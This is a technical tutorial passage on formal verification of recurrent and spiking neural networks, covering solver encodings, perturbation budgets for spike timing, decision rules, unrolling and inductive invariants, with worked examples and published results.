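# Verifying spiking and recurrent neural networks with SMT and related solvers

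## How recurrent and spiking networks keep state, and what a solver decides

Formally verifying a neural network means trying to prove that it meets a stated requirement on every input in a given set. Testing covers only the inputs that were tried. The requirement may be that an image classifier keeps its answer when a few pixels change slightly, or that a controller's output never passes a limit. A feed-forward network computes its output from the current input alone, so the proof concerns a single pass through the layers. Recurrent and spiking networks carry values over from one moment to the next, so the same input can lead to different outputs depending on what came before it. A proof about these networks has to cover whole sequences of inputs and every internal state they can produce.

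### The recurrent update

A simple recurrent network computes its hidden layer at time step t as

v(t) = ReLU(W x(t) + H v(t−1) + b).

Here x(t) is the input at step t. The hidden state v(t−1) contains the layer's values from the previous step and starts at zero. W and H are matrices of learned weights, b is a vector of learned constants, and ReLU(z) = max(0, z) replaces every negative number with zero. If H is zero, the formula describes an ordinary feed-forward layer.

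*Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (Jacoby, Barrett and Katz, 2020) illustrates the update with a single hidden neuron for which W and H are 1 and b is 0. The inputs 0.5, 1.5, −1 and −3 give the values 0.5, 2, 1 and 0. The third value is positive despite the negative input because the neuron adds its previous value, 2. At the fourth step the sum is −2, which ReLU sets to 0, so the earlier inputs no longer affect later values.

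The LSTM (long short-term memory) and the GRU (gated recurrent unit), two widely used designs, add gates to this memory. A gate is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies another value. The network computes it from the input and the previous hidden state, using an S-shaped function. In an LSTM, the new memory is the old memory times one gate, plus a candidate value times another gate. The candidate is also the output of a curved function, so the update contains products of nonlinear functions. ReLU is much easier for a solver to handle because it is a straight line on either side of zero. Ehlers (2017), *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, mentions an earlier control problem with curved neurons and curved dynamics, where 26 nodes were already a challenge for a leading solver of the time.

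### The spiking neuron

Neurons in a spiking network send each other all-or-nothing pulses, called spikes, instead of real numbers. The main attraction is low energy use. A spike is a 1, so multiplying it by a weight only requires reading the weight from memory, and a silent neuron uses little energy. *Training Spiking Neural Networks Using Lessons From Deep Learning* (Eshraghian, Ward and colleagues, 2021) lists drones, nerve implants and audio processing among the uses.

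The most common model is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, or LIF neuron. It keeps a running sum, the membrane potential p, and updates it at each step in this way:

p(t) = γ p(t−1) + weighted input at step t;
if p(t) ≥ θ, the neuron spikes and θ comes off p(t).

The leak γ lies between 0 and 1, and θ is the threshold. *Towards Efficient Formal Verification of Spiking Neural Network* (Seong, Kim and Ko, 2024) defines the neuron similarly, with a one-step delay before a spike takes effect in the next layer. The leak has a physical origin. In 1907 Louis Lapicque stimulated the nerve of a frog's leg and concluded that a neuron behaves roughly like a circuit with a resistor and a capacitor. Charge drains from such a circuit exponentially, so the leak multiplies the potential by the same factor at each time step.

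In this example, γ = 0.5, θ = 1, and the neuron receives the same weighted input at every step. The table shows the potential just before any subtraction.

| Step | Input 0.60 | Input 0.51 | Input 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.510 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.900 | 0.765 | 0.750 |
| 3 | 1.050, spike | 0.893 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.625 | 0.956 | 0.938 |
| 5 | 0.913 | 0.988 | 0.969 |
| 6 | 1.056, spike | 1.004, spike | 0.984 |

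With an input of 0.6, the neuron spikes at step 3, keeps the remaining 0.05 of potential, and then spikes every third step. With an input of 0.5, the potential after t steps is 1 − 0.5^t, which never reaches 1. Lowering the input from 0.51 to 0.50 therefore removes the spike, and every downstream neuron loses it as an input. A ReLU network's output, by contrast, changes continuously with its input. The result also depends on the time horizon T, the number of steps over which one checks a property. At T = 5, neither 0.51 nor 0.50 produces a spike, but at T = 6, 0.51 does.

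The neuron stays silent forever only in exact arithmetic. A program that stores the potential as a 32-bit floating-point number cannot represent 1 − 0.5^25. Under the usual rounding rule it stores 1, and the neuron fires at step 25. A solver that reasons over the real numbers would therefore prove that the neuron never fires, even though it does when the program runs.

The definition of the neuron also varies between papers. Eshraghian and colleagues require the potential to strictly exceed θ and subtract θ one step later, and they also describe a variant that resets the potential to zero. The neuron in *A Formal Tool for Verification of Probabilistic Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) resets to zero, keeps its potential from falling below zero, and fires with a probability that depends on the potential. These choices can change when a neuron spikes. Suppose the neuron from the table receives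 one weighted input of 3 and then nothing. Immediate subtraction leaves 2, which decays to 1 and causes a second spike at the next step. Subtraction one step later gives 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, so there is no second spike, and neither is there one with a reset to zero. Removing the leak (γ = 1) yields the integrate-and-fire neuron, which is common in low-power chips. Its potential does not decay, so a constant input of 0.01 makes it fire at step 100. A proof about one variant does not carry over to another, so the neuron's equations are the first thing to check in any published result.

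### Turning numbers into spikes

Rate coding represents a number by how many spikes an input sends. Typically, a program scales each pixel's brightness to between 0 and 1 and uses it as the probability of a spike at each step. The network's answer is the output neuron with the most spikes. Since the spikes are random, the same image can give a different spike pattern on each run. Latency coding, which some papers call temporal encoding, gives each input a single spike, with larger numbers represented by earlier spikes. The answer is the output neuron that fires first. Eshraghian and colleagues found that rate coding reduces accuracy less, while latency coding needs fewer spikes and so less energy. Latency coding also gives a verifier far fewer patterns to consider. Over 8 steps, one input has 256 possible spike patterns if it may spike or stay silent at each step, but only 8 if it spikes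 exactly once.

In event-driven computing, a neuron computes only when a spike or a change arrives, not at every clock tick. Event cameras supply this kind of data, since each pixel reports only changes in brightness, with a time resolution of microseconds. Sigma-delta networks apply the idea to ordinary numbers, with neurons that send changes and receivers that add them up. A LIF neuron fits the scheme well because k steps without input only multiply its potential by γ^k, and the hardware can apply that factor when the next spike arrives. If a solver uses a separate set of variables for each time step, its formula still includes the steps without input.

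### The query and its two answers

To verify a property, one gives the solver a condition on the inputs, a set of constraints that represents the network (its encoding), and the negation of the property. The solver searches for values that satisfy all of these at once. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver decides whether any values make a formula of logic and arithmetic true. In *SMT-Based Modeling and Verification of Spiking Neural Networks*, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) used Z3, a popular SMT solver, to analyse spiking networks for two small benchmarks, the Iris flower data and the MNIST handwritten digits.

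The formula describes a violation of the property. If the solver finds values that satisfy the formula, it returns "sat" with those values, including a counterexample, which is an allowed input that makes the network violate the property. If no such values exist, it returns "unsat", and the property holds for every allowed input. Newcomers often reverse the two results and take "sat" to mean that the property holds.

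Jacoby and colleagues give the example of a small feed-forward network with one input x, two hidden neurons and the output y = ReLU(x) + 2 ReLU(−x). The property is that y stays below 20 whenever x is at most 5. The solver searches for a counterexample with x ≤ 5 and y ≥ 20, and the answer is sat, with x = −10 and y = 20. For their one-neuron recurrent network, they allow any inputs between −3 and 3 over five steps and ask whether the output can reach 16. Each step can add at most 3, so the output never exceeds 15 and the answer is unsat.

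Anyone can check a sat answer by running the network on the counterexample, but an unsat answer depends on the solver and the encoding being correct. The rules of the yearly competition for neural network verifiers reflect this difference, as described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). When two tools disagree, the tool that returned sat must supply a counterexample, which the organisers run through a fixed reference program. The input must satisfy the original condition exactly. If the output meets the violation condition only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool keeps its points, but the result cannot overturn another tool's unsat. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, including the winner, which had one such case. Requiring solvers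 to produce a checkable proof for each unsat remains a longer-term goal of the competition.

### Splitting into cases

Linear programming algorithms can efficiently decide whether a list of linear inequalities has a solution. A ReLU cannot be written as such a list, but each of its two cases can. Either its input is at least zero and the output equals the input, or its input is at most zero and the output is zero. An SMT solver chooses a case for each ReLU and passes the resulting linear inequalities to an arithmetic procedure.

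The network y = ReLU(x) + 2 ReLU(−x) has two ReLUs, so the solver checks four cases for an input that gives y ≥ 20. If only the first ReLU is active, then x ≥ 0 and y = x, so y cannot exceed the input bound of 5. If only the second is active, then y = −2x, and any allowed input with x ≤ −10 is a counterexample. The other two cases force x = 0 and y = 0, so neither contains a counterexample. Narrowing the inputs to −8 ≤ x ≤ 5 limits y to 16 in the second case. None of the four cases then contains a counterexample, which proves that y stays below 20.

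A network with n ReLUs has up to 2^n such combinations. The problem is NP-complete even for simple networks and linear conditions, and no known method avoids exponential effort in the worst case. In practice a solver visits only a fraction of the combinations. When the inequalities for a partial choice contradict each other, it discards every way of completing that choice and records the conflict to avoid repeating it. It also uses bounds. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (Duong, Xu and colleagues, 2024) works through a network with four hidden neurons, hence 16 combinations, and the property that one output exceeds the other. The verifier computes the lowest possible value of the first output minus the highest possible value of the second. A positive result would prove the property. The first estimate is −0.17, and linear programming raises it to −0.09. This is still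 too low to prove the property, but the tighter bounds also show that one neuron is always active, which leaves eight combinations. The verifier then splits on a second neuron. In the inactive branch the estimate rises to 0.0001, which proves the property for four combinations, so only the active branch needs further splitting.

A spiking neuron splits in the same way at each time step. If p ≥ θ, the neuron spikes and subtracts θ from its potential, and if p < θ, the potential stays as it is. For example, the property might be that the neuron from the table, given a constant input x between 0.55 and 0.60, spikes within three steps. The negation is that it stays silent at all three. On that branch the potentials are x, 1.5x and 1.75x. The neuron is silent at step 3 only if 1.75x < 1, so x must be below about 0.571. The solver returns sat and may give x = 0.56. If the lower limit is 0.58 instead,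 the potential at step 3 is at least 1.015, so the solver returns unsat.

Mixed-integer linear programming, or MILP, expresses the same choice with a variable that may only be 0 or 1. Let c be the input of a ReLU, with known bounds l ≤ c ≤ u on either side of zero, and let d be its output. The constraints are

d ≥ 0, d ≥ c, d ≤ u·a, d ≤ c − l(1 − a), with a equal to 0 or 1.

Setting a = 1 forces d = c, and a = 0 forces d = 0. The solver branches on the value of a, much as an SMT solver branches on the two halves. For a LIF neuron, a variable s marks the spike, and the potential after the subtraction is p − θs.

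The threshold causes a problem that ReLU does not, because a neuron is silent when p < θ and linear programming has no strict inequalities. One workaround is to write p ≤ θ − ε for some tiny ε, such as one millionth. But the neuron with input 0.5 has a potential of about 0.99999905 at step 20, which is too high for silence under this rule and too low for a spike. In exact arithmetic, the constraints then have no solution, so the solver returns unsat whatever the property is. Writing p ≤ θ is safer. It lets the neuron stay silent at exactly θ, when it should spike, which can cause a false alarm but not a false proof. SMT solvers accept strict inequalities, so neither workaround is needed.

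A method is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if it always proves or refutes the property, given enough time. The encoding with the gap ε is unsound, while exact case splitting is sound and complete. Many faster methods replace the network with a relaxation, a simpler set that contains all of the network's behaviours and some that it can't produce. These methods are still sound, because if nothing in the set violates the property, the network can't violate it either. But a violation found in the set may be one of the behaviours that the network can't produce.

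Even a complete solver may reach the user's time limit before it finds an answer. The result is then a timeout, which leaves the property undecided. In VNN-COMP 2026, the limit was 20 seconds per question for a small sentence classifier and 480 seconds for networks that recognise traffic signs, and a timeout earned no points. A study that counted timeouts as evidence of robustness would overstate its results.

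### What time adds

On networks without memory, α,β-CROWN, the winner of VNN-COMP 2026, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track. These included all 18 on an image classifier with 138 million parameters and 123 of 200 on small vision transformers. ACT, a lower-ranked tool, returned unsat on all 200 transformer questions. At least three of the competing tools accept recurrent networks, but none of the networks that Ladner and colleagues describe is recurrent or spiking.

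The number of case splits grows with the number of time steps, T, because the solver must consider each neuron's possible cases again at every step. One spiking neuron over three steps has up to 8 combinations of spike and silence, and 100 neurons over 20 steps have up to 2^2000. Unrolling also makes the network larger as T grows, because it copies the network once per time step so that its memory becomes ordinary connections between the copies. Jacoby and colleagues point out that practical applications can involve hundreds of steps.

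Errors also accumulate. A verifier that works with bounds computes them for each step from the bounds for the step before, so any slack carries over. In a recurrent network whose memory feeds back with weight 2, an excess of 0.1 in an upper bound can grow to more than 100 in ten steps. The leak of a spiking neuron shrinks such errors, but the threshold can enlarge them again in a single step. Suppose the bounds place the potential of the neuron from the table between 0.98 and 1.02. If the neuron stays silent, its potential is between 0.98 and 1, and if it spikes, its potential drops to between 0 and 0.02. A verifier that keeps a single interval must then allow everything from 0 to 1, so an uncertainty of 0.04 has grown to 1. With an input of 0.6 at the next step, the neuron is certain to spike if it was silent before and certain not to if it has just spiked. It therefore spikes exactly once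 over the two steps, but the single interval allows zero, one or two spikes.

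## Stating the property: allowed changes, decision rule and time horizon

Before running a solver, someone has to turn an informal requirement, such as "the classifier should tolerate small timing errors", into a formula. They have to decide which inputs to allow, how to read the network's output, what to claim about it and how many time steps to cover. An unsat answer proves only the claim that these decisions define.

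### What may change in the input

The allowed inputs are usually one original input and every input within a perturbation budget of it. For example, a single input neuron might send 10100, with spikes at steps 1 and 3 and none at steps 2, 4 and 5. Let x(t) be the original value at step t and x′(t) the changed one.

The budget most familiar from image classifiers limits each value separately:

|x′(t) − x(t)| ≤ ε for every step t.

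Limiting the change in each input value to at most ε suits real-valued inputs such as brightness. For spikes, which are either 0 or 1, any ε below 1 allows no change, while ε = 1 allows all 32 possible patterns over five steps. If a network receives the same image at every step, the formula must also include x′(t) = x′(1) for every step t. Otherwise the solver may alter the image differently at each step.

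A flip budget limits how many spikes may appear or disappear:

the sum of |x′(t) − x(t)| over all inputs and steps ≤ Δ.

Seong and colleagues apply it to rate-coded networks, following *SMT-Based Modeling and Verification of Spiking Neural Networks*. A proof for these networks covers one spike train drawn at random from an image, along with its neighbours, so a second spike train drawn from the same image needs its own proof.

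Timing budgets keep every spike but let it move. If spike k moves by d(k) steps, there are three natural limits, all of which appear in work by Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Time Is All It Takes*:

- shift per spike: |d(k)| ≤ Δ for every spike;
- total shift: the sum of all |d(k)| ≤ Δ;
- moved spikes: at most Δ spikes have d(k) ≠ 0.

Two spikes from the same input must not land on the same step. Seong and colleagues use the total shift for latency coding because a flip would break the rule of one spike per input.

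The last kind of budget limits how many frames can change, where a frame is all the input values at one step. Das (2025), in *Modeling and Verification of Sigma Delta Neural Networks*, allows at most Δ frames to change, with at most δ values changed in each frame and each value changed by at most ε. Setting a whole frame to zero represents a lost video image. For a 28 × 28 image, changing one frame can change 784 values.

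| A budget of 1 | Trains it allows besides 10100 |
|---|---|
| Change per value (ε = 1) | all 31 others |
| Flipped spikes | 00100, 11100, 10000, 10110, 10101 |
| Shift per spike | 01100, 11000, 10010, 01010 |
| Total shift | 01100, 11000, 10010 |
| Moved spikes | 01100, 11000, 10010, 00110, 00101, 10001 |
| Frames set to zero | 00100, 10000 |

A flip changes the number of spikes, while the three timing budgets only allow spikes to move, so the flip budget and the timing budgets never allow the same changed train. A network could therefore be robust to one flip and still fail when a spike arrives one step late.

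### How to read the output

Suppose two output neurons, A and B, have the following scores, and each spikes whenever its score is at least 2.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

A wins if the decision rule picks the higher score at the last step, the first spike or the higher average score. B wins if the rule picks the neuron with the most spikes, or takes a majority vote in which each step votes for its higher score. The input coding does not determine the decision rule. The experiments in *Adversarial Training for Probabilistic Spiking Neural Networks* (2018), for example, include networks that code inputs by spike time but decide by spike count.

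Spike counts, spike times and votes are whole numbers, so ties are common and the formula must specify how to treat them. Seong and colleagues require the original label's neuron to fire strictly before all the others, which makes a tie a violation. Their solver experiments mostly use five time steps (T = 5), numbered 0 to 4, with a delay of one step per layer. The output neurons can therefore fire only at steps 2, 3 and 4, and the encoding assigns step 4 to any neuron that never fires. If the correct neuron fires at step 4 and the other nine stay silent, the solver reports a violation because all ten have the same assigned spike time.

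Das settles ties the other way. The original label needs at least as many votes as any other, so a tie counts as robust. Neither rule necessarily matches the program in use, which often returns the tied label with the lowest number. To match such a program, the violation for an original label c should read:

votes(j) ≥ votes(c) for some j < c, or votes(j) > votes(c) for some j > c.

Das's printed formula combines the definition of each step's vote with the requirement on the majority, and the query negates both together. Taken literally, this would let a solver assign a vote to a label that did not have the highest score, so every query would return sat. Das reports many unsat results, so the program presumably differs from the printed formula. A reimplementation should assert the vote definitions and negate only the requirement on the majority.

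### What to claim about the output

The most common claim is local robustness, which means that every input within the budget gets the same label as the original. That label need not be correct, so if the network misclassifies the original image, the proof shows that every input within the budget gets the same wrong label. Das also describes global robustness, which extends the claim to the whole input space. No classifier of real-valued inputs with more than one label can satisfy this literally, because some inputs lie right next to the boundary between two labels.

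For controllers, the property is usually a range that the output must stay within. Gupta, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Configuring Safe Spiking Neural Controllers for Cyber-Physical Systems through Formal Verification*, converted five ReLU controllers for pendulums and adaptive cruise control into spiking networks. They required each output, averaged over T steps, to stay within the range [l, u] that another tool had computed for the original controller. One query checks for an output of at least u and another for an output of at most l, and the range is verified only if both are infeasible. An output of exactly u counts as a violation although it lies within the range, which can only cause a false alarm. The claim covers a single control decision, and Gupta and colleagues leave to future work whether a pendulum stays upright over many decisions.

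Temporal properties connect events at different steps. "The neuron fires within k steps of every stimulus" means that if a stimulus arrives at step t, the neuron must spike at one of the steps t to t + k. A violation is a stimulus at step t with no spike from step t through step t + k. With a fixed horizon T, the formula should leave out stimuli after step T − k, because the time allowed for a response would run past T.

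*A Formal Tool for Verification of Probabilistic Spiking Neural Networks* lists three properties that De Maria and colleagues verified in earlier work: tonic spiking (a steady input produces regular spikes), integrator behaviour (inputs that arrive close together make the neuron fire) and excitability (a stronger input makes it fire more often). If neurons fire at random, the claim also needs a probability, for example that a response occurs within k steps in at least 95% of cases. *Probabilistic Modeling of Spiking Neural Networks with Contract-Based Verification* (Yao, De Maria and De Simone, 2025) studies whether a circuit meets its reaction-time requirement when each of its parts meets a similar one.

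### A fixed horizon or all time

A proof for T steps is enough for a classifier that answers after T steps and then clears its state. It does not cover the next T steps of a monitor that runs for hours without clearing its state, because those steps generally do not start from the zero state used in the proof. Proving a property for all time requires an inductive invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that every step preserves.

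Averaging the output does not remove the dependence on T. In a small example by Gupta and colleagues, a network with constant input outputs 4, 6, 4, 6, 5 and 5, so the running average is 4, 5, 4.67, 5, 5 and 5. A requirement that the average be at least 4.5 fails at T = 1 and holds from T = 2 to T = 6.

Their double-pendulum controller leaves its safe range at T = 1, 2 and 3 but stays within it at T = 4. At T = 3, its mean squared errors relative to the ReLU controller were 0.36 and 0.07 on the two outputs. Both met the target of 0.4, so the accuracy test did not reveal the violation. More steps do not always help. The single-pendulum controller's output exceeded its upper limit of −0.543 at every T they checked, from 4 to 20. The computed upper bound on that output was −0.485 at T = 7, −0.425 at T = 8, −0.501 at T = 10 and −0.439 at T = 15.

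### What attacks show about timing changes

Yu and colleagues attacked networks that classify event-camera recordings of gestures, handwritten digits, and objects and animals. They divided each recording into 10 time bins. They then used full access to the network to search for new spike times that would change a correct label without adding or removing a spike.

When every spike could move by one bin, the attack succeeded on 92% to 100% of recordings, depending on the network and dataset. On the gesture data, moving at most 4,000 spikes, or 2.45% of them, succeeded about 99% of the time. These figures are for inputs that record only whether a bin contains an event. Inputs that record the number of events were harder to attack. Against one gesture network, attacks with a total shift of 8,000 steps succeeded 65% of the time with counts and 99.6% without them. Training on retimed recordings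 was a poor defence for inputs without counts because accuracy on unaltered gestures fell from 95% to between 23% and 48%.

Yu and colleagues call these changes realistic because event cameras have timestamp noise and readout delays. That argument is only partly convincing, because a budget of one bin per spike covers much larger timing errors as well as small ones. One bin is a tenth of a recording, whereas the cameras resolve time to microseconds, and a small timing error moves an event into the next bin only if the event is close to the boundary.

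The number of bins also matters. For a gesture network without counts, the success rate at a total shift of 8,000 fell from 98.5% with 10 bins to 29.1% with 40. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of occupied bins, but each step is also a quarter as long, so the same total shift covers a quarter as much time. A timing budget should therefore be stated with the length of a step in milliseconds.

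Dikmen (2026) tested a much smaller change in *Aggregate accuracy conceals concentrated temporal vulnerability in a spiking speech classifier*. The network recognises 35 spoken commands from event counts in 5-millisecond bins. For each of 100 recordings, Dikmen tried every way of moving a single count to a neighbouring bin, which gave 725,070 inputs in total.

Of the 84 recordings that the network originally classified correctly, 13 had at least one move that made the answer wrong. Five recordings accounted for 93% of these harmful moves, while another had only one out of 6,941 possible moves. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 84.00% to 84.54%, because other moves corrected wrong answers. Trying 100 random moves per recording would reveal, on average, fewer than eight of the 13 vulnerable recordings. Dikmen tried every move, which proves that the program that actually ran is robust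 to this change on the other 71 recordings.

Dikmen also found label changes that no perturbation budget describes. Padding recordings with empty bins to equalize their lengths within a batch changed 344 of 9,981 labels. The network sums its scores over all steps, but leaving the added steps out of the sum restored only 26 of those labels, so the padding had also changed how the network processed the original steps. Reversing the order of recordings within each batch changed 531 labels, because the program mixed values from different recordings in the same neuron's state. A proof about the network's equations for one input at a time would not detect this error.

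### Which budgets cover these attacks

A flip budget of 1 covers none of the timing attacks, because moving a spike removes it from one step and adds it at another. For inputs that record only whether a spike occurred at each step, a budget of 2 covers any single move. Covering 4,000 moves takes 8,000 flips, but that budget also allows inputs with thousands of extra or missing spikes, so the solver may return a counterexample that no retiming could produce. Requiring each input neuron to keep its original number of spikes prevents this. A budget of 2k flips then allows exactly the inputs in which at most k spikes have moved.

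Das's frame budget covers Dikmen's moves with Δ = 2, δ = 1 and ε = 1, but it too allows changes in the number of events. A total shift of 1 describes them exactly, provided that several events may share a bin. The formula that Seong and colleagues use assumes one spike per input, but running totals extend it to any number. Let C(t) be the number of spikes that an input has sent up to step t, and C′(t) the same number after the change. If the final totals are equal, the smallest total shift between the two trains is

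the sum of |C′(t) − C(t)| over all steps.

The spike train 10100 has running totals 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, and 01010 has 0, 1, 1, 2, 2. They differ by 1 at two steps, so the total shift is 2. If each spike may move by at most one step, the running totals C and C′ of the original and changed trains must satisfy C(t−1) ≤ C′(t) ≤ C(t+1) at every step t. SMT solvers can handle both this condition and a limit on the total shift, since an absolute value splits into two linear cases.

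The size of the budgets is a bigger obstacle than their form. Seong and colleagues verified total shifts of 1 with a solver and up to 2 by trying every input. The attacks on gesture recordings without counts used total shifts of 2,000 to 8,000.

### Why run times alone cannot rank results

Seong and colleagues compared rate coding and latency coding on 14 MNIST images, with 10 hidden neurons, T = 5 and a budget of 1. The solver took an average of 3,657 seconds for rate coding. For latency coding, it took 2,660 seconds when the network was robust and 1,616 when it was not. The difference in times can't be attributed to the coding alone, because the properties also differed. A budget of 1 allowed one flipped spike under rate coding, but a shift of one time step under latency coding. The rate-coded network chose the output with the most spikes, while the latency-coded network chose the first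 output to fire. The networks were also trained separately, with accuracies of 52% and 59%.

The rate-coded network was not robust on any of the 14 images, while the latency-coded one was robust on 11. A solver can stop at the first counterexample, so queries that return sat often finish sooner, and the average solving time over all images depends partly on how many are robust. On the non-robust images alone, queries for the latency-coded network were solved about twice as fast as those for the rate-coded one with 10 hidden neurons, and four to five times as fast with 20. This suggests that latency-coded queries are easier to solve, but the comparison does not separate the effect of the coding from that of the budget, the decision rule or the trained weights.

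Gupta and colleagues needed only 0.07 seconds for an inverted-pendulum controller that also has 10 hidden neurons, even with a longer horizon of T = 10. That controller has four inputs, but only two could vary, and the query concerned an output range. A fair comparison of solvers or encodings must keep the network, the allowed inputs, the decision rule and T the same, as Das does when timing identical queries with and without extra bounds.

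## Recurrent networks: copying the network for each time step or proving an invariant

The two main ways to verify a recurrent network both reduce the problem to questions about a feed-forward network, which existing solvers can handle. Unrolling makes one copy of the network per time step. The invariant method keeps a single copy and proves that every step preserves a bound on the network's memory. The one-neuron network of Jacoby and colleagues is small enough to work through by hand with both methods. Its update is v(t) = ReLU(x(t) + v(t−1)), starting from v(0) = 0. Every input lies between −3 and 3, and the question is whether the output can reach 16 within five steps.

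### One copy per time step

Unrolling writes out the update once for each step:

v(1) = ReLU(x(1))
v(2) = ReLU(x(2) + v(1))
v(3) = ReLU(x(3) + v(2))
v(4) = ReLU(x(4) + v(3))
v(5) = ReLU(x(5) + v(4))

This is a feed-forward network with five inputs and five ReLUs, and the solver checks whether any of the five values can be 16 or more. The answer is unsat, as before, because each step adds at most 3. If the limit were 15, the answer would be sat, with an input of 3 at every step as the counterexample.

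The unrolled network computes exactly what the original does, so the method is as sound and complete as the solver it uses. The method requires a known number of steps. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) points out that the input alone determines this number; for example, a sentence of 12 words takes 12 passes.

*Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems* (Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues, 2019) presents RNSVerify, the first general verification tool for recurrent networks, which is based on unrolling. The networks control an agent, so each output changes the environment and therefore the next input. For each time step, the formula encodes the agent's observation, the network's action and the environment's response. A MILP solver then searches for a violation.

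Akintunde and colleagues tested RNSVerify on a network with 16 hidden units that pushes a pendulum left or right to keep it upright. One property was that after three steps the pendulum should be no more than π/70 radians (about 0.045) to the left of vertical. RNSVerify found a counterexample in which the pendulum starts upright and at rest, the network pushes left every time, and the pendulum reaches 0.046 radians to the left. They had replaced the pendulum's equations with a small ReLU network that approximates them, so a proof from RNSVerify applies to the approximation and not necessarily to the pendulum.

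An unrolled network receives all its inputs at the first layer, so the inputs for later time steps must be carried forward to the layers that use them. Akintunde and colleagues tried two ways of doing this. The first multiplies each time step's input by the input weights at the start and carries the 16 results forward. The second carries the two original numbers, angle and angular velocity, and multiplies them at the layer where they are used. For eight steps, the first version had 11,130 variables and took between 240 and 693 seconds, while the second had 4,970 variables and took about 0.7 seconds.

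A reimplementation should route the waiting inputs around the ReLUs, because the printed definition applies ReLU to every hidden layer and would turn a waiting −3 into 0. In the one-neuron network, the inputs 3 and −3 would then produce 3 and 3 instead of 3 and 0. Akintunde and colleagues say the waiting inputs pass through unchanged, so their program presumably avoids the problem.

RNSVerify also repeats work. Each decision depends on the whole history of observations, and the tool unrolls the network afresh for every decision, using one copy for the first, two for the second, and so on, for a total of 36 copies over eight steps. *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Hosseini and Lomuscio, 2023) keeps the hidden state of each step as variables and reuses them at the next step, so eight steps need only eight copies.

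In *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025) compared RNSVerify with the shared encoding on a simulated lunar lander whose network has two recurrent layers of 32 units. For five steps, RNSVerify took 7,972 to 8,649 seconds and the shared encoding took 78 to 84. From six steps on, RNSVerify reached the 10,000-second time limit. The shared encoding handled ten steps in 1,392 to 2,241 seconds, and computing bounds first, which fixes the state of some ReLUs in advance, cut this to between 396 and 553. Much of RNSVerify's running time therefore came from its repeated copies. Without the bounds, the shared encoding still took over 200 times as long for ten steps as for one, which took about 6 seconds.

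### Why the copies are expensive

Unrolling a network with n memory units over T steps adds (T−1)·n nodes. This comes to 4 nodes for the one-neuron example, 112 for 16 units over 8 steps, and 17,900 for 100 units over 180 steps.

The size matters because every known algorithm for verifying feed-forward ReLU networks takes exponential time in the worst case. Guy Katz and others proved in 2017 that the problem is NP-complete. Verifying a recurrent network over a fixed number of steps is also NP-complete. It is at least as hard because a feed-forward network is a recurrent network whose memory weights are all zero, and it is still in NP because unrolling produces an ordinary feed-forward network.

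Gated units also make each copy harder to verify. An LSTM unit computes five S-shaped functions and three products of variables at each step, and a GRU computes three of each. Unrolling 100 LSTM units over 100 steps gives 50,000 S-shaped functions and 30,000 products. MILP and linear SMT solvers cannot express either exactly. The S-shaped functions also contain the exponential function, and it is a famous question in logic whether any algorithm can decide all formulas about real numbers that include it. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) lists a paper by Isac, Zohar, Barrett and Katz that connects this question to neural network verification. Relaxation tools instead enclose each curve between straight lines, but Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, note that the resulting errors pass through the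 recurrent connections and accumulate.

### One copy and a bound on the memory

Let m be the stored value v(t−1) that the one-neuron network reads at step t. We claim that m ≤ 3(t−1) at every step. This is true at step 1, where m = 0. If it is true at step t, the new value ReLU(x + m) is at most 3 + 3(t−1) = 3t, and the network reads this value as m at step t + 1. By induction, the bound holds at every step. At step 5, m is at most 12 and the output is at most 15, which answers the question without copying the network for each time step.

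Jacoby and colleagues automated this argument in a tool called RnnVerify, which passes its queries to Marabou, a solver for feed-forward networks.

1. Build the snapshot network. This means cutting the memory connection, making m an ordinary input, and adding the time t as a further input. The snapshot has only one node more than the original, whatever T is.
2. Propose a bound m ≤ α(t−1), where α is a number still to be found. RnnVerify uses a lower bound of the same form. For this neuron it is zero, since a ReLU is never negative.
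3. Check the base case. At t = 1 both m and α(t−1) are zero, so the bound holds for any α.
4. Run the inductive query. It asks for an x between −3 and 3, a t between 1 and 5 and an m between 0 and α(t−1) for which ReLU(x + m) > αt. Unsat means that every step preserves the bound. Sat means that α is too small.
5. Run the final query. It uses the same ranges and asks whether ReLU(x + m) ≥ 16. Unsat proves the property. Sat means that this bound is too loose to prove it, so a smaller α may help.
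6. Choose a new α by binary search and return to step 4.

If the search starts with α between −8 and 8, it takes four rounds:

| α | Inductive query | Final query |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | sat: at t = 1, x = 3 gives 3, above 0 | not needed |
| 4 | unsat: 3 + 4(t−1) is below 4t | sat: at t = 5, m = 16 and x = 3 give 19 |
| 2 | sat: at t = 1, x = 3 gives 3, above 2 | not needed |
| 3 | unsat: 3 + 3(t−1) equals 3t | unsat: the output is at most 15 |

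Any α from 3 up to, but not including, 3.25 proves the property.

The sat answer for α = 4 is a false alarm. It relies on a memory of 16 at step 5, when no allowed inputs can produce more than 12. The answer also gives no input sequence to run, because it describes a single moment. Describing exactly which hidden states are possible would remove such false alarms, but according to *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this is at least as hard as counting the inputs for which a feed-forward network violates a property. Confirming a real violation requires finding an input sequence by other means, such as unrolling or an attack.

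### Several memory units

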